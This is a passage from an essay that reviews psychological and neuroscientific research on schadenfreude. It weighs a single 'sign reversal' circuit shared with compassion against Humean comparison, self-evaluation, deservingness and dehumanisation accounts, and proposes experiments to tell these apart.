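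Dvash and colleagues (2010), in *The envious brain*, come closer to isolating a pleasure that needs no simulation. Their volunteers played a game of chance alongside another supposed player, who won or lost more than they did. Volunteers who had lost money still expressed joy if the other player had lost more, and those who had won still expressed envy if the other player had won more. Activity in the ventral striatum followed a similar pattern. The other player's larger loss didn't restore the volunteer's money, but it left the volunteer better off by comparison. The result favours appraisal only mildly, because a volunteer might also have imagined how the other player felt.

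### When a rival team fails

Cikara, Botvinick and Fiske (2011), in *Us Versus Them*, scanned 18 devoted baseball fans, 11 who supported the Boston Red Sox and 7 who supported the New York Yankees. The fans rated their rival team 8 or 9 on a scale from love (1) to hate (10). They watched simple animations of baseball plays and rated their pleasure, anger and pain from 1 to 4 after each one. Some plays, which the researchers called the pure schadenfreude condition, showed the rival team failing against the Baltimore Orioles, so the fan's own team wasn't involved.

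Fans enjoyed the rivals' failures against the Orioles more than they enjoyed plays between two neutral teams. The ventral striatum became active when a play went well for them, and the anterior cingulate and right insula when it went badly. Fans with more activity in part of the ventral striatum reported more pleasure (a correlation of 0.41). Two weeks later, they also reported a greater likelihood of harming rival fans in particular (0.44). Most of the harm that fans said they were likely to do was mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their likelihood of heckling at an average of 7.5 for a rival fan and 5.2 for an Orioles fan, and their likelihood of hitting at 1.8 for a rival fan and 1.3 for an Orioles fan.

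The evidence for these correlations is weak. Both are significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts evidence in the predicted direction alone. The correlation with harm uses brain activity averaged over three kinds of play, including successes by the fans' own team, so it isn't specific to schadenfreude. With 18 people, the difference between 0.44 for brain activity and 0.37 for reported pleasure is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that brain activity predicted harm better. They did avoid the problem that worried Begley, since they chose the brain regions without using the ratings.

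Nobody in the animations was hurt. A batter who is out may be disappointed, but the fans saw only a moving ball and a caption. They could be pleased because they judged the play bad for a team they hate, so of the four accounts, the study best supports appraisal without simulation. Even the pure schadenfreude condition doesn't completely exclude self-interest. The experimenters stressed that no single play settled a game or the league standings, but the Orioles, Yankees and Red Sox all played in the same division, so a Yankees defeat helped the Red Sox.

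Another result suggests that people enjoy a rival's failure for more than what they gain from it. Cikara describes an experiment in which hardcore soccer fans smiled more intensely when a rival team missed a penalty than when their own team scored. If the fans cared only about the score, they should have enjoyed their own team's goal at least as much. Surprise at the miss may have contributed, since players usually score from penalties.

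Researchers have long studied these reactions through facial expressions, partly because people don't like to admit to gloating. In 1989 John Lanzetta and Basil Englis recorded people's facial muscle activity and skin responses while they watched someone they expected to work with or compete against. Observers' responses tended to match an expected partner's and oppose an expected competitor's, which showed that merely expecting to compete could produce counter-empathy.

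PsyPost's *Schadenfreude* (2013) describes a later experiment in which Cikara and Fiske measured smiling through the cheek muscles. Participants saw photographs of elderly people, students, drug addicts and rich professionals, each paired with an event such as winning five dollars or getting soaked by a taxi. They smiled more at the bad events than at the good ones only when the person pictured belonged to a group they envied. In a further experiment, participants read different descriptions of an investment banker, in which he gave clients free advice, spent his bonuses on drugs, or had lost his job but still dressed for work. Fiske says that envy depended on his being both successful and competitive, and went away when the researchers changed these things.

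A smile shows that the observer's reaction has changed from negative to positive, but not whether the brain reversed a simulated feeling or the pleasure came from another source. Facial results are therefore compatible with all four accounts. Also recording the brow, as Byrnes's reader suggested, could show whether the observer was sorry as well as pleased.

### What a quiet insula means

The shock experiments count against sign reversal only if insula activity measures how strongly the observer simulates the other person's pain. It could instead measure how upset the observer is, in which case sign reversal predicts what Singer found in men. The insula responds to the fair player's pain because simulating it is unpleasant, but simulating the cheat's pain is pleasant, so the insula responds little and the nucleus accumbens responds. The simulation could be equally strong in both cases, but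 take place elsewhere in the brain.

The baseball study gives this reply some support, because the insula and cingulate became active when plays went badly for the fans, although nobody was in pain. A finding mentioned in *Empathic Neural Responses Predict Group Allegiance* gives it some support too: the response to another person's pain also shrinks when the observer believes the victim is being paid a lot to endure it. The observer has no reason to dislike someone who is well paid, and the shock or needle presumably hurts just as much, but there is less to be upset about.

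If the reply is right and the insula reflects the observer's own displeasure, then its response to a friend's pain is no longer good evidence that people simulate pain at all. That weakens the case for sign reversal, because this response was a main reason to believe in the shared input that sign reversal needs. A defender can't treat insula activity as simulation when a friend is hurt and as the observer's own distress when a rival is. The placebo experiments would still offer some support for simulation, since they don't rely on the insula alone.

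Research on groups that aren't obviously rivals makes the insula even harder to interpret. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* (2018) describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched a needle or a cotton swab touch someone's face. The needle increased activity in the insula and cingulate when the face belonged to their own group, but did not increase activity in the cingulate when it belonged to the other group. There was no sign of gloating, which suggests that people can feel less empathy without feeling pleasure. Competition may still contribute to the reduction, since Richins, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Empathic responses are reduced to competitive but not non-competitive outgroups*, found it only for competitive outgroups.

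Other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (2021), a meta-analysis, notes that the insula and cingulate responded more to the emotions of outgroup members in some experiments and to those of ingroup members in others. It also cites greater activity in the ventral striatum for ingroup members, which can't be gloating. Some of the conflict probably comes from the variety of tasks, since looking at an angry face is very different from watching a fellow fan get a shock. But the conflict still means that a handful of experiments with 16 or 18 people per group aren't enough to show that rivalry always lowers activity in the insula and raises it in the striatum.

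Overall, the evidence favours two separate components over one reversed signal. People who watch outsiders in pain can respond more weakly without apparent pleasure, and baseball fans can feel pleasure when there is no pain to share. If gloating were made of simulated pain, the weaker response and the pleasure should not occur separately so easily. Byrnes could answer that he never meant to explain the baseball fans' kind of pleasure, because he allows for other sources of reward. That is fair, but the main brain evidence for gloating over actual pain then comes from the men in Singer's study and the soccer fans in Hein's, and their results fit suppression at least as well as reversal.

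### A switch too small to see

Another defence of Byrnes's view is that the reversal happens where these scanners can hardly detect it. He guesses that the "friend" and "enemy" neurons are in the hypothalamus, which in humans is about the size of an almond. The voxels in the baseball study were about 3 millimetres across, so both groups of neurons could easily lie in a single voxel. If one group stopped firing as the other started, the voxel's average activity might not change at all.

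The brainstem evidence is also hard to interpret. Using a 1.5-tesla scanner, which is fairly weak by current standards, Singer and colleagues found a response there when participants saw the fair player in pain. But the peaks for women and men were about 19 millimetres apart. They can hardly belong to one small cluster of cells, so the result can't show that a particular circuit has changed its sign.

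So these studies' failure to detect a reversal is weak evidence that none occurred. But the same limitation prevents the scans from supporting Byrnes, and it doesn't explain why insula activity fell. A switch in the hypothalamus acts on the simulation after the brain has produced it, so to explain the fall, Byrnes must assume either that the insula registers the observer's distress or that the switch sends a signal back to the cortex that weakens the simulation. The second assumption would make his theory a mixture of reversal and suppression, because the enemy setting would both weaken the simulated pain and make what remains of it pleasant.

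The timing of brain responses might help distinguish these accounts, even though location doesn't. If a switch acts after the simulation, the brain's first response to a rival's pain should resemble its first response to a friend's, and the two should diverge later. *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses* (2019) places counter-empathy late in the response to other people's payoffs, which fits this prediction. But the competing-responses account also allows an early sympathetic response and a later pleasure that overtakes it. A full-strength early response would mainly count against the version of suppression in which people never share the rival's pain.

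### Measuring the simulation

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happens when an observer simulates the pain more strongly and nothing else changes. An experimenter could give a disliked opponent the same shock forty times, tell the participant each time that the pain was 6 out of 7, and ask the participant after each shock how pleasant it was to watch. People's attention wanders, so the participant would simulate the pain vividly on some trials and barely on others.

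If *w* is −1 and *b* is 0, a weak simulation of −2 gives a reward of +2 and a strong one of −6 gives +6, so the participant should be most pleased when she simulates most strongly. If *w* is +0.5 and *b* is +3, the same two simulations give +2 and 0, so she should be least pleased when she simulates most strongly. If *w* is zero, as in complete suppression or in appraisal without simulation, her pleasure should not depend on the simulation. Because she knows on every trial how much the shock hurt, hatred of Spinoza's kind would contribute the same amount each time and couldn't produce a misleading positive result.

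Nobody can measure the simulation well. The best candidate is a classifier trained on the participant's own pain, but those of Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues mostly detected a friend's pain with a d′ of only 0.2 or 0.3. A d′ of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15 between the classifier's output and whether the other person was in pain. If the classifier's output also correlated at 0.15 with the strength of a participant's simulation, and her pleasure correlated at 0.4 with that strength, the measured correlation between output and pleasure would be about 0.06. Researchers would need roughly 2,200 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Singer's participants each saw the cheat get ten painful shocks, so a similar experiment would need about 220 people. With forty shocks each, it would need about 55, or rather more because trials from one person tend to resemble each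 other.

Attention could also explain a positive correlation between simulation and pleasure. On trials when the participant pays more attention, she may both simulate the opponent's pain more and think more about how much he deserves it. Her pleasure would then rise with the simulation even if the pleasure came entirely from thinking that he deserves the pain.

Experimenters could address this better by manipulating the simulation than by waiting for it to vary. They could ask participants before some trials to imagine how the shock feels to the opponent, and before others to judge how long it lasts. Every trial could begin with a reminder of the opponent's offence, to keep it equally prominent. Sign reversal predicts that imagining the shock will make watching it more enjoyable. The competing-responses account predicts that it will make watching less enjoyable, as does the suppression account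 if imagining the pain restores the empathy that rivalry had reduced. Appraisal alone predicts little change.

Byrnes could object that imagining an opponent's feelings might briefly make participants see him as a friend. To check this, the experimenter could ask participants after each trial how much they dislike the opponent. If they disliked him as much as ever but still enjoyed his shock less after imagining it, Byrnes would have to explain why simulating an enemy's pain more strongly made it less rewarding.

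Adding a third person who had neither helped nor harmed the participant would help to distinguish suppression from competition. If rivalry reduces empathy, the classifier should detect less shared pain for the opponent than for this stranger when the participant only watches. If sympathy persists but is outweighed by a stronger pleasure, the classifier should detect about the same amount of shared pain for both.

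## Explanations of gloating that need no simulation

In the formula reward = *w* × *f* + *b*, the term *b* covers pleasures that don't come from simulating the victim's feelings, such as gaining money, feeling relief, having a better chance of winning and seeing a cheat punished. The argument that such pleasures are enough to explain gloating is nearly three centuries old. If they are, compassion and schadenfreude don't come from one process.

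### Another's misery as a yardstick

In *Of malice and envy*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume traces malice to comparison. He argues that we usually judge a thing against something else rather than by its own worth. If a man warms one hand and cools the other, the same water will feel cold to the first and hot to the second. We judge our own lives this way too, so another person's misery makes our happiness look greater, which is pleasant, and another's happiness makes ours look smaller, which hurts.

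Hume calls this "a kind of pity reverst". That sounds like sign reversal, but the process is different. Suppose a woman would put her own life at 6 out of 10, and her satisfaction with it shifts by half the gap between her and her neighbour. If he is also at 6, she feels like a 6. If his business fails and he drops to 2, she feels like an 8. She gains two points from his failure, and all she needs is a rough idea of how he is doing. (The numbers aren't Hume's.)

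He points out that the same thing happens within one person's life. Remembering past pain is pleasant when we are content, and remembering past pleasure is sad when we have nothing as good now. A friend-or-enemy switch couldn't produce these reversals, because nobody else is involved.

Hume also defines malice as joy in another's misery without any enmity to cause it. He calls ill will towards someone who has harmed us revenge. Byrnes's circuit can't easily produce the malice Hume wants to explain, because it requires the observer to regard the sufferer as an enemy before the sufferer's pain can please her.

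Hume accepts that we share other people's feelings. He says another's pain is painful to us "consider'd in itself" and pleasant only when we compare it with our own state. His theory therefore keeps *w* positive and puts the pleasure in *b*, as Spinoza's does, but Hume also tries to predict whether the pain or the pleasure will be stronger.

In *Of greatness of mind*, Hume imagines being safe on land and wanting to enjoy his safety. Thinking about people at sea in a storm helps a little. Seeing a distant ship in danger of hitting the rocks helps more. But if the ship comes so close that he can see the horror on the passengers' faces and hear their cries, he feels compassion instead of pleasure. Hume explains that sympathy turns an idea of a feeling into the feeling itself, which takes a livelier idea than comparing his situation with theirs does.

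Suppose the observer's idea of an enemy's suffering varies in vividness from 0 to 1. Comparison gives pleasure equal to three times the vividness. Sympathy has no effect up to 0.5, but above that it subtracts ten times the excess. The observer's net pleasure is then +0.6 at a vividness of 0.2, +1.5 at 0.5, and −0.6 at 0.8, so gloating is greatest at a middling distance, where the idea is only moderately vivid. Sign reversal instead predicts that the suffering will please the observer more the more vividly he or she represents it.

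Some people seem to want to get closer to others' suffering. The torturer who insists on seeing his victim's face is a problem for Hume's claim that nobody has "so savage a heart" as to enjoy the nearby wreck. Hume could reply that the torturer hates his victim, so his pleasure isn't malice in Hume's sense. This reply protects the theory but leaves out much of what people now call schadenfreude.

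A second difficulty is that comparison can produce a pleasure that isn't gloating. In the lines of Lucretius that Hume quotes in a footnote to the shipwreck, the pleasure comes from seeing troubles one is free from, not from anyone's distress. A man who is glad to be on dry land hardly wishes that more ships would sink. Comparison explains gloating better when the observer's own standing is at stake. Hume says that a common soldier envies his sergeant more than his general, and that a poet is not apt to envy a philosopher. If the same holds for gloating, people should gloat mostly over near-equals in their own field.

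### Rivals and partners

Self-interest is an even simpler source of pleasure in another's loss. Hume, in *Of the mixture of benevolence and anger with compassion and malice*, describes two people of the same trade looking for work in a town that can support only one of them, and two merchants in partnership. Self-interest alone makes each tradesman glad of his rival's losses and sorry for his gains, and makes each merchant feel the reverse about his partner.

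These are the same four reactions that made sign reversal attractive, but in Hume's example they follow from who gets the money. If a £100 job goes to the rival, I lose £100. If it goes to a partner with whom I share everything equally, I gain £50. The sign changes between the two cases without any mental process reversing it, and I needn't consider how either man feels.

Self-interest can't fully explain gloating, since the people assigned to the Eagles and Rattlers reacted to gum on a rival's trousers even though they gained nothing material from it. Modern psychologists have mostly looked for less material gains.

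### Repairing one's opinion of oneself

A person may feel better about herself when someone else does badly. Wilco van Dijk and his colleagues tested this idea in *Self-esteem, self-affirmation, and schadenfreude* (2011). In two studies, participants with low self-esteem felt more threatened by a high achiever, which increased their schadenfreude towards him. The effect was weaker when participants could first affirm their own worth. Van Dijk told Live Science, in *Schadenfreude Explained*, that after doing so "they don't need the misfortune of others to feel better anymore".

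An earlier experiment by Richard Smith and colleagues (1996) made the threat more concrete. In what was presented as a career advice programme, students learned about a male peer who was clearly superior or inferior to them. Some then learned that medical schools had turned him down. Students who felt more inferior to the superior peer were more pleased by his rejection.

In-Mind's *Why do we sometimes enjoy the misfortune of others?* describes two ways a student might benefit when a peer is rejected. The rejection makes him less enviable, which removes the pain of envying him. It also gives her someone less fortunate to compare herself with, which can improve her view of herself. Only the first benefit requires her to have envied him, and the second is close to what Hume calls comparison.

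Self-affirmation is a useful manipulation because it doesn't change the achiever's misfortune. If people's pleasure comes from his disappointment, they should be just as pleased after they have thought well of themselves. But Byrnes can reply that bad feelings about the achiever may make people see him as more of an enemy. Affirmation could then reduce their pleasure by preventing this, even if the pleasure comes from simulating his disappointment.

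### Another country's defeat

That reply is weaker when the threat comes from someone other than the victim. In *Malicious Pleasure* (2003), Leach, Spears and colleagues studied 147 Dutch psychology students just after the 1998 soccer World Cup, in which Croatia had unexpectedly beaten Germany 3–0. Dutch students in a pilot study saw Germany as a rival, but Germany was in another part of the draw, so its defeat didn't help the Netherlands.

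Half the students first answered questions that reminded them how poor their country's World Cup record was compared with Brazil's. The other half answered questions about politics and economics. Separately, some students had to think about the Netherlands' 4–2 defeat by Brazil before rating their feelings about Germany's defeat, while others rated Germany's defeat first. Each reminder increased schadenfreude towards Germany by very roughly half a standard deviation, judging by the published test statistics.

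Germany had done nothing to cause either threat. Leach and colleagues take this as support for Nietzsche's idea that enjoying another's misfortune can be an "imaginary revenge" for feeling inferior, and that almost any rival can be the target. Students who were more interested in soccer also gloated more, and the reminder of Brazil's superiority had the most effect on those with little interest. Dislike of Germans predicted schadenfreude too, but the two reminders still had an effect after the researchers controlled for it.

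To explain these results, a defender of sign reversal has to say that thinking about Brazil made the students see Germany as more of an enemy. This is possible, since bad feelings about one match may have lingered while they thought about the next. The researchers measured liking for Germany before the reminders, so they can't tell whether it changed. They could test this explanation by putting students in a bad mood with something unrelated to status, such as miserable weather. If only the general bad feeling matters, that should increase gloating over Germany just as well.

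The students' sympathy is harder to explain with a single signed value. They rated how sympathetic and sad they felt about the losers, as well as how pleased. If one value moves from positive to negative, people who gloat more should sympathise less, but the correlation between the two groups of feelings was only 0.09. The reminder of the match against Brazil increased schadenfreude without detectably changing sympathy, although the reminder of Brazil's better record did reduce sympathy. Gloating therefore seems able to rise without sympathy falling, which also counts against the idea that it depends on suppressing empathy. I wouldn't rely heavily on this, because the two ratings may also have measured other things, such as a habit of giving high or low numbers, and few Dutch students probably felt very sorry for the German soccer team.

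### Getting what one deserves

None of this explains why people enjoy the fall of someone who has never threatened them, such as a corrupt official in a distant country. Norman Feather's work on deservingness is more helpful here. In The Psychologist, he describes his proposal that people judge an outcome by whether it matches the action that led to it. A good outcome after a good action seems deserved, and so does a bad outcome after a bad action.

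Deservingness can also be calculated by multiplying signs. A good action or outcome counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, and the product is +1 when the outcome is deserved and −1 when it isn't. A student who did no work and got a high mark scores −1 × +1 = −1, and an observer may resent the mark even if she doesn't want one like it. If he later fails, the score is −1 × −1 = +1, so the failure is deserved. The calculation resembles Byrnes's formula, but its signs represent what the student did and what happened to him, not what he feels.

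Leach and colleagues report an experiment by Feather and Sherman (2002) in which people who thought a peer's achievement was undeserved took more pleasure in his later failure, as the deservingness account predicts. The result is weaker evidence that this judgment causes the pleasure, because people may decide that a success was undeserved when they already dislike the person who had it.

Another result from Leach and colleagues suggests that judgments about what a rival deserves can reduce gloating as well as increase it. In 2000 Italy knocked the Netherlands out of the European Championship and then lost the final to France. Dutch students considered Italy the stronger team, and its success more legitimate than Germany's. An appeal for honesty reduced gloating over Italy among students with little interest in soccer, though one might expect it to bring out more. Perhaps they felt on reflection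 that Italy had earned its success. They may also have been exaggerating their pleasure before, because they thought Dutch people were supposed to be pleased.

All these experiments change what the observer thinks about the victim or herself, and none measures whether she simulates his distress. They show that such judgements affect gloating, but not how. A judgement could please her directly, through *b*, or it could turn the victim into an enemy and make his simulated pain pleasant. An experiment would distinguish these explanations if its victim suffered a loss without distress, or distress without a loss.

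### Whether gloaters see their victims as less than human

Shensheng Wang, Scott Lilienfeld and Philippe Rochat, psychologists at Emory University, have combined these explanations in one model. They reviewed three decades of research and proposed that schadenfreude has three related forms: aggression, rivalry and justice (Emory University, *Schadenfreude sheds light on the darker side of humanity*, 2018). The fans who enjoy a hated team's defeat, the student who enjoys a superior peer's rejection and the observer who enjoys a wrongdoer's punishment seem to be examples. Wang and his colleagues think the forms have different origins in childhood and go with different personality traits.

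Wang and colleagues also think the forms of schadenfreude have something in common, writing that dehumanisation "appears to be at the core of schadenfreude". Psychologists use "dehumanisation" in several senses, one of which is seeing other people as having less of a mind than members of one's own group. If someone gloats because she sees the victim this way, we would expect her to represent his feelings less than she would a friend's.

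Byrnes's formula instead predicts that dehumanising an enemy should reduce the pleasure of seeing him suffer, because the observer's reward depends on how much displeasure he seems to feel. If she thinks he feels half as much, her reward halves, and if she sees him as a machine, it falls to zero.

Dehumanisation by itself wouldn't explain why anyone is pleased, though, since people don't gloat over broken objects. It could at most remove the sympathy that would otherwise prevent the pleasure, which would still have to come from aggression, rivalry or a sense of justice. It also fits poorly with justice, because a person has to think that a wrongdoer knew what he was doing before she can think that he deserves to suffer for it.

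Wang's reason is also fairly weak. He says that situations that produce schadenfreude, such as conflicts between groups, tend to promote dehumanisation too. But a conflict can have both effects without either being at the core of the other.

Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, question whether the dehumanisation occurs at all. They tested infrahumanisation theory, which holds that people deny outsiders the emotions they consider uniquely human. Supporters of the theory had found that people attribute more guilt and remorse to their own group than to others. Since these emotions are unpleasant, favouritism towards one's own group did not seem to fully explain the finding.

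Enock and colleagues noticed that guilt and remorse are unpleasant to feel but make a good impression on other people. Schadenfreude, by contrast, is pleasant to feel but unkind. Earlier experiments had varied whether an emotion was pleasant, but not whether it was kind. So participants might have attributed to their own group the emotions that reflect well on it, whether or not those emotions were distinctively human.

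To separate the two, they asked 60 people to rate how uniquely human, pleasant to feel and prosocial each of 54 emotions is. They then ran thirteen preregistered experiments with 1,690 participants. The outsiders included Muslims (as seen by Christians), criminals, child molesters, people who refused vaccines and people who ignored social distancing rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. The first six experiments broadly reproduced the old findings. The next six included both prosocial and antisocial emotions, and participants attributed fewer prosocial emotions but more antisocial ones to outsiders. Participants didn't deny outsiders uniquely human emotions in general. A final experiment found the same pattern between groups that the researchers had made up.

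This is good evidence that people needn't think of outsiders as having less emotion, and may instead think of them as having worse emotions. Enock and colleagues cite a related point by the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom about Nazi propaganda, which called Jews ruthless, corrupt and treacherous, words that make little sense for an animal or a machine. If people see a rival as spiteful, they have a reason to think he deserves his misfortune, so these results fit the deservingness account rather well.

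The experiments don't directly refute Wang's claim. They measured which emotions people attribute to outsiders, not how much pain people think an injured rival feels or how much they enjoy his pain. They also tested only one theory of dehumanisation. People could credit a rival with jealousy and arrogance in general but forget about his mind at the moment he falls over. However, Cikara and colleagues found that people on a competing team thought rivals minded their misfortunes as much as teammates did, which makes it less likely that schadenfreude depends on underestimating the victim's distress.

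If Enock and colleagues are right, they have ruled out one alternative to the simulation hypothesis but haven't supported the hypothesis itself, since knowing that a rival is miserable isn't the same as simulating his misery.

### Testing the explanations on particular cases

In ordinary misfortunes, the victim's loss, his distress and his desert are mixed together. They are partly separate in the cases of a rival who loses a prize but doesn't mind, a rival who suffers in secret without losing any status, and a hypocrite whose misconduct comes out.

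| Account | Loses a prize but doesn't mind | Suffers in secret, keeps his status | Hypocrite exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reversal | No pleasure, and annoyance if he seems cheerful | Pleasure that grows with his apparent pain | Pleasure if the observer sees him as an enemy and he seems upset |
| Gain in self-evaluation | Pleasure if the prize affected her standing relative to his | Little, unless she compares their happiness | Pleasure, especially if he had made her feel inferior |
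| Deservingness | Pleasure if he didn't deserve the prize | Little, unless he has done wrong | Strong pleasure, even if he is nobody's rival |
| Gain for one's group | Pleasure if his group loses standing | Little | Pleasure if he represents a rival group |

The most direct test of whether gloating needs the victim's distress would be to show people a loser who doesn't mind losing. The baseball fans and the Dutch students were pleased by defeats without seeing anyone suffer, which favours the accounts based on gain. But nobody told them that the losers didn't mind, so they could have imagined the losers' disappointment. Participants in the Polish experiment smiled less when an opponent who had provoked them stayed calm, but his calm meant that the punishment had failed. A lost prize would avoid this problem, because the loser has lost it whether he cares or not.

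An experimenter would have to convince participants that the rival really didn't care, since people who say so after losing are often lying. She could show them a message the rival wrote to a friend before the result, saying that he had entered only to please his mother and hoped not to win. If participants were just as pleased by his defeat as by the defeat of a rival who badly wanted the prize, it would be hard to argue that their pleasure came from simulating disappointment.

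The best case for sign reversal is pleasure at suffering that others can't see. Suppose a woman learns by accident that a colleague she dislikes has agonising migraines, which he hides so well that his work and reputation don't suffer. If she is pleased, a gain in status doesn't explain her pleasure. The men who watched a cheat receive shocks seem to have responded in this way, but they probably also thought he deserved it. The Eagles and Rattlers had no such reason to gloat over each other, yet they reported some pleasure at their rivals' mishaps. One of these mishaps was sitting in gum in a park, but even that is a little humiliating and may have lowered the rival's status.

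Hume's theory also allows the woman to be pleased, because she can compare her colleague's pain with her own comfort. If she has migraines too, the contrast disappears, and on Hume's account most of her pleasure should as well. Sign reversal predicts that she will be at least as pleased as before, since someone who knows what a migraine feels like should find it easier to simulate one. This test would be imperfect, because a shared illness might make the colleague seem more like a friend, but experimenters could check for that by asking participants how much they like him.

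Several explanations apply at once to gloating over a hypocrite. Take a politician who campaigns against tax avoidance and turns out to have money hidden abroad. Exposure takes away a reputation for honesty that he did not deserve. Comparison may also contribute. Hume says in his discussion of pride that another person's high opinion of himself can diminish us in our own eyes, even when we are sure he is no better than we are. A politician who lectures the public about honesty may have this effect, and his exposure would undo it.

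Sign reversal can explain the pleasure if the public came to see him as an enemy and so enjoys his embarrassment. But suppose the newspapers discover his hidden money ten years after his death. I suspect many people would still be pleased, even though he can no longer be embarrassed. Byrnes could answer that they imagine how he would have felt. If so, they should enjoy the news less when they learn he was shameless and would have laughed. His shamelessness might instead make the exposure more satisfying if the deservingness account is right.

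### Several processes with one name

Different cases seem to favour different explanations, so the word "schadenfreude" may cover several processes with similar results. A student's relief when a brilliant classmate fails, a fan's delight at a rival team's defeat and the public's satisfaction at a hypocrite's exposure could come from different judgements. Simulation might be needed only for pleasure in a rival's pain itself, when it brings no benefit and the rival has done nothing to deserve it.

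Byrnes could accept this, since he allows for other sources of reward, but the single-process hypothesis would become much narrower. Compassion would share its mechanism with only one kind of gloating, possibly an uncommon one, and most everyday schadenfreude would be irrelevant to the hypothesis.

An experiment could tell participants about a rival and vary separately whether he kept or lost a prize, whether he was miserable or content for an unrelated reason, and whether he had cheated or played fair. If participants were pleased that he lost the prize even when he was content, their pleasure would have a source other than his distress. If the loss pleased them more when he had cheated, desert would matter too. The case that would inform Byrnes's account is a rival who played fair and kept the prize but was miserable anyway. If participants enjoyed his misery, neither the prize nor desert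 could explain their pleasure, though Hume's comparison still could.

To rule that out too, the experimenters could make the misery more vivid, for instance by showing a video of the rival in tears instead of a written summary. On Hume's account, a vivid enough video should turn the pleasure into pity, whereas on Byrnes's it should increase the pleasure, unless it is harrowing enough to overwhelm the viewer or it makes the rival seem like a friend.

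## Whether compassion and gloating vary together across people

Some people respond to almost any misfortune with compassion, and others with laughter. If one circuit produces both reactions, people with a stronger circuit should have more of each, so those who suffer most with their friends should, other things being equal, also gloat most over their enemies. If separate processes produce them, temperament, illness or a drug could change one reaction without changing the other.

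In Byrnes's terms, let *k* be the overall strength of a person's circuit, so that r = *k* × *a* × *f* × *p*. Suppose Ann's *k* is 1 and Ben's is 0.5. With the earlier values for an injured player, Ann's reward is −0.24 when he is a friend and +0.24 when he is an enemy. Ben's rewards are −0.12 and +0.12, so Ann is both more compassionate and more gloating than Ben.

But people also differ in whom they regard as enemies. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben have equally strong circuits and ten acquaintances each. Ann counts nine of hers as friends and one as an enemy, while Ben counts five as friends and five as enemies. If all ten suffer the same injury, Ann's sympathy adds up to 2.16 and her gloating to 0.24, while Ben's sympathy and gloating each add up to 1.20. Ann is more compassionate than Ben and gloats less, although their circuits are equally strong.

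A single circuit can therefore produce a positive or a negative correlation between general empathy and schadenfreude, depending on how people differ. A negative correlation doesn't refute a shared circuit, and a positive one wouldn't prove it, because some people react strongly in general and could score high on both even if the circuits were separate.

Brain damage can be more informative, depending on what is damaged. Byrnes guesses that separate neurons signal "friend" and "enemy", so an injury to one group could remove compassion and spare gloating even if the rest of his hypothesis is right. Brain damage would be strong evidence against the hypothesis only if someone lost the ability to simulate other people's displeasure but still enjoyed an enemy's suffering for its own sake.

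### Questionnaires about laughing at strangers

People who score high on schadenfreude usually score low on empathy. Crysel and Webster (2018), in *Schadenfreude and the spread of political misfortune*, developed a twelve-item schadenfreude questionnaire and gave it to 261 people online. Schadenfreude correlated at −0.56 with empathy and at 0.50 with psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness and a lack of remorse. Half the items describe misfortunes that do little harm, such as walking into a closed glass door, and the other half describe more harmful ones, such as failing or getting low grades. The more harmful half correlated more strongly with psychopathy (0.54) than the milder half did (0.31).

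Some of the negative correlation between empathy and schadenfreude probably reflects people's wish to look good, since those who gave more socially desirable answers also reported more empathy and less schadenfreude. But adjusting for this, using the published correlations, only weakens the correlation from −0.56 to about −0.50.

Siamro and Jordan found weaker and less consistent correlations. In 392 American adults, schadenfreude correlated at −0.47 with sharing other people's feelings and at −0.12 with understanding them. In 331 Canadian adults, the figures were −0.19 and −0.11. In 378 Canadian students, schadenfreude was unrelated to a general measure of empathy (−0.02). Each study used a different empathy questionnaire, which may partly explain why the results differ. Even the strongest of these correlations leaves more than three quarters of the variation in schadenfreude unexplained,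 so gloating is evidently not just a lack of empathy.

The bigger problem for the single-circuit hypothesis is that no item in either questionnaire describes the victim as a rival or somebody the reader dislikes. Siamro and Jordan's schadenfreude items mention someone splashed by a passing car, someone who loses heavily at a casino, and couples in films who break up. Crysel and Webster's mention someone who just misses the bus. On Byrnes's account, a high score would come from someone who places a negative value on strangers, and such a person should also report little sympathy for them. His theory therefore predicts the negative correlation, but so do the other theories.

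The questionnaires allow a slightly better test. If a negative friend-enemy value causes gloating, it should also cause displeasure at other people's good fortune, so the same people should be prone to both. In Siamro and Jordan's five samples, the two tendencies correlated at between 0.35 and 0.58. When the researchers analysed how answers to items from eight questionnaires varied together, one general tendency accounted for 30 per cent of the variation. When they allowed for two tendencies, pleasure at misfortune separated from displeasure at good fortune. These look more like two related traits than a single trait. The relation needn't come from simulation, because an envious person who dislikes being outdone has a reason for both reactions.

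A better study would ask each participant to name five people they like and five they dislike, and to rate how strongly. Participants would then say how they would feel if each person suffered the same misfortune. Among participants who gave similar ratings, researchers could test whether those who feel the most sympathy for people they like also gloat the most over people they dislike. They would also need to ask how participants would feel about their own gains and losses, to adjust for people who have strong feelings about everything. A clear positive correlation after this adjustment would be the first evidence from personality research that favours a shared circuit.

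### Psychopathy and imagined pain

The questionnaire studies concern mild psychopathy in the general population. Clinicians assess severe psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from an interview and the person's records. One group of items covers shallow emotion, callousness and manipulation, and another covers an unstable and antisocial life. A score of 30 or more counts as high.

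Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 had high psychopathy scores and 40 had scores of 20 or below. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and in similar but painless ones. The researchers told them to imagine the events happening to themselves in some blocks of pictures and to someone else in others.

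The men with high scores had more activity in the anterior insula than those with low scores when they imagined their own pain, but less when they imagined another person's pain. When imagining another person's pain, the high scorers also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which Decety and colleagues thought "could suggest" that they found other people's distress pleasant or exciting.

These men responded strongly to their own imagined pain, which suggests that they could represent pain well but had difficulty applying this to other people. Byrnes can explain that difficulty, since he thinks sympathy fails when the social attention reflex doesn't occur. But without the reflex, no signal about the other person's displeasure gets through, so there is nothing to turn into pleasure. To explain the striatal response as reversal, he would have to say that the signal did get through, that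 the men placed a negative value on an anonymous hand, and that the insula was quiet because they weren't upset. Reduced empathy plus a reward from some other source is a simpler description of the scans.

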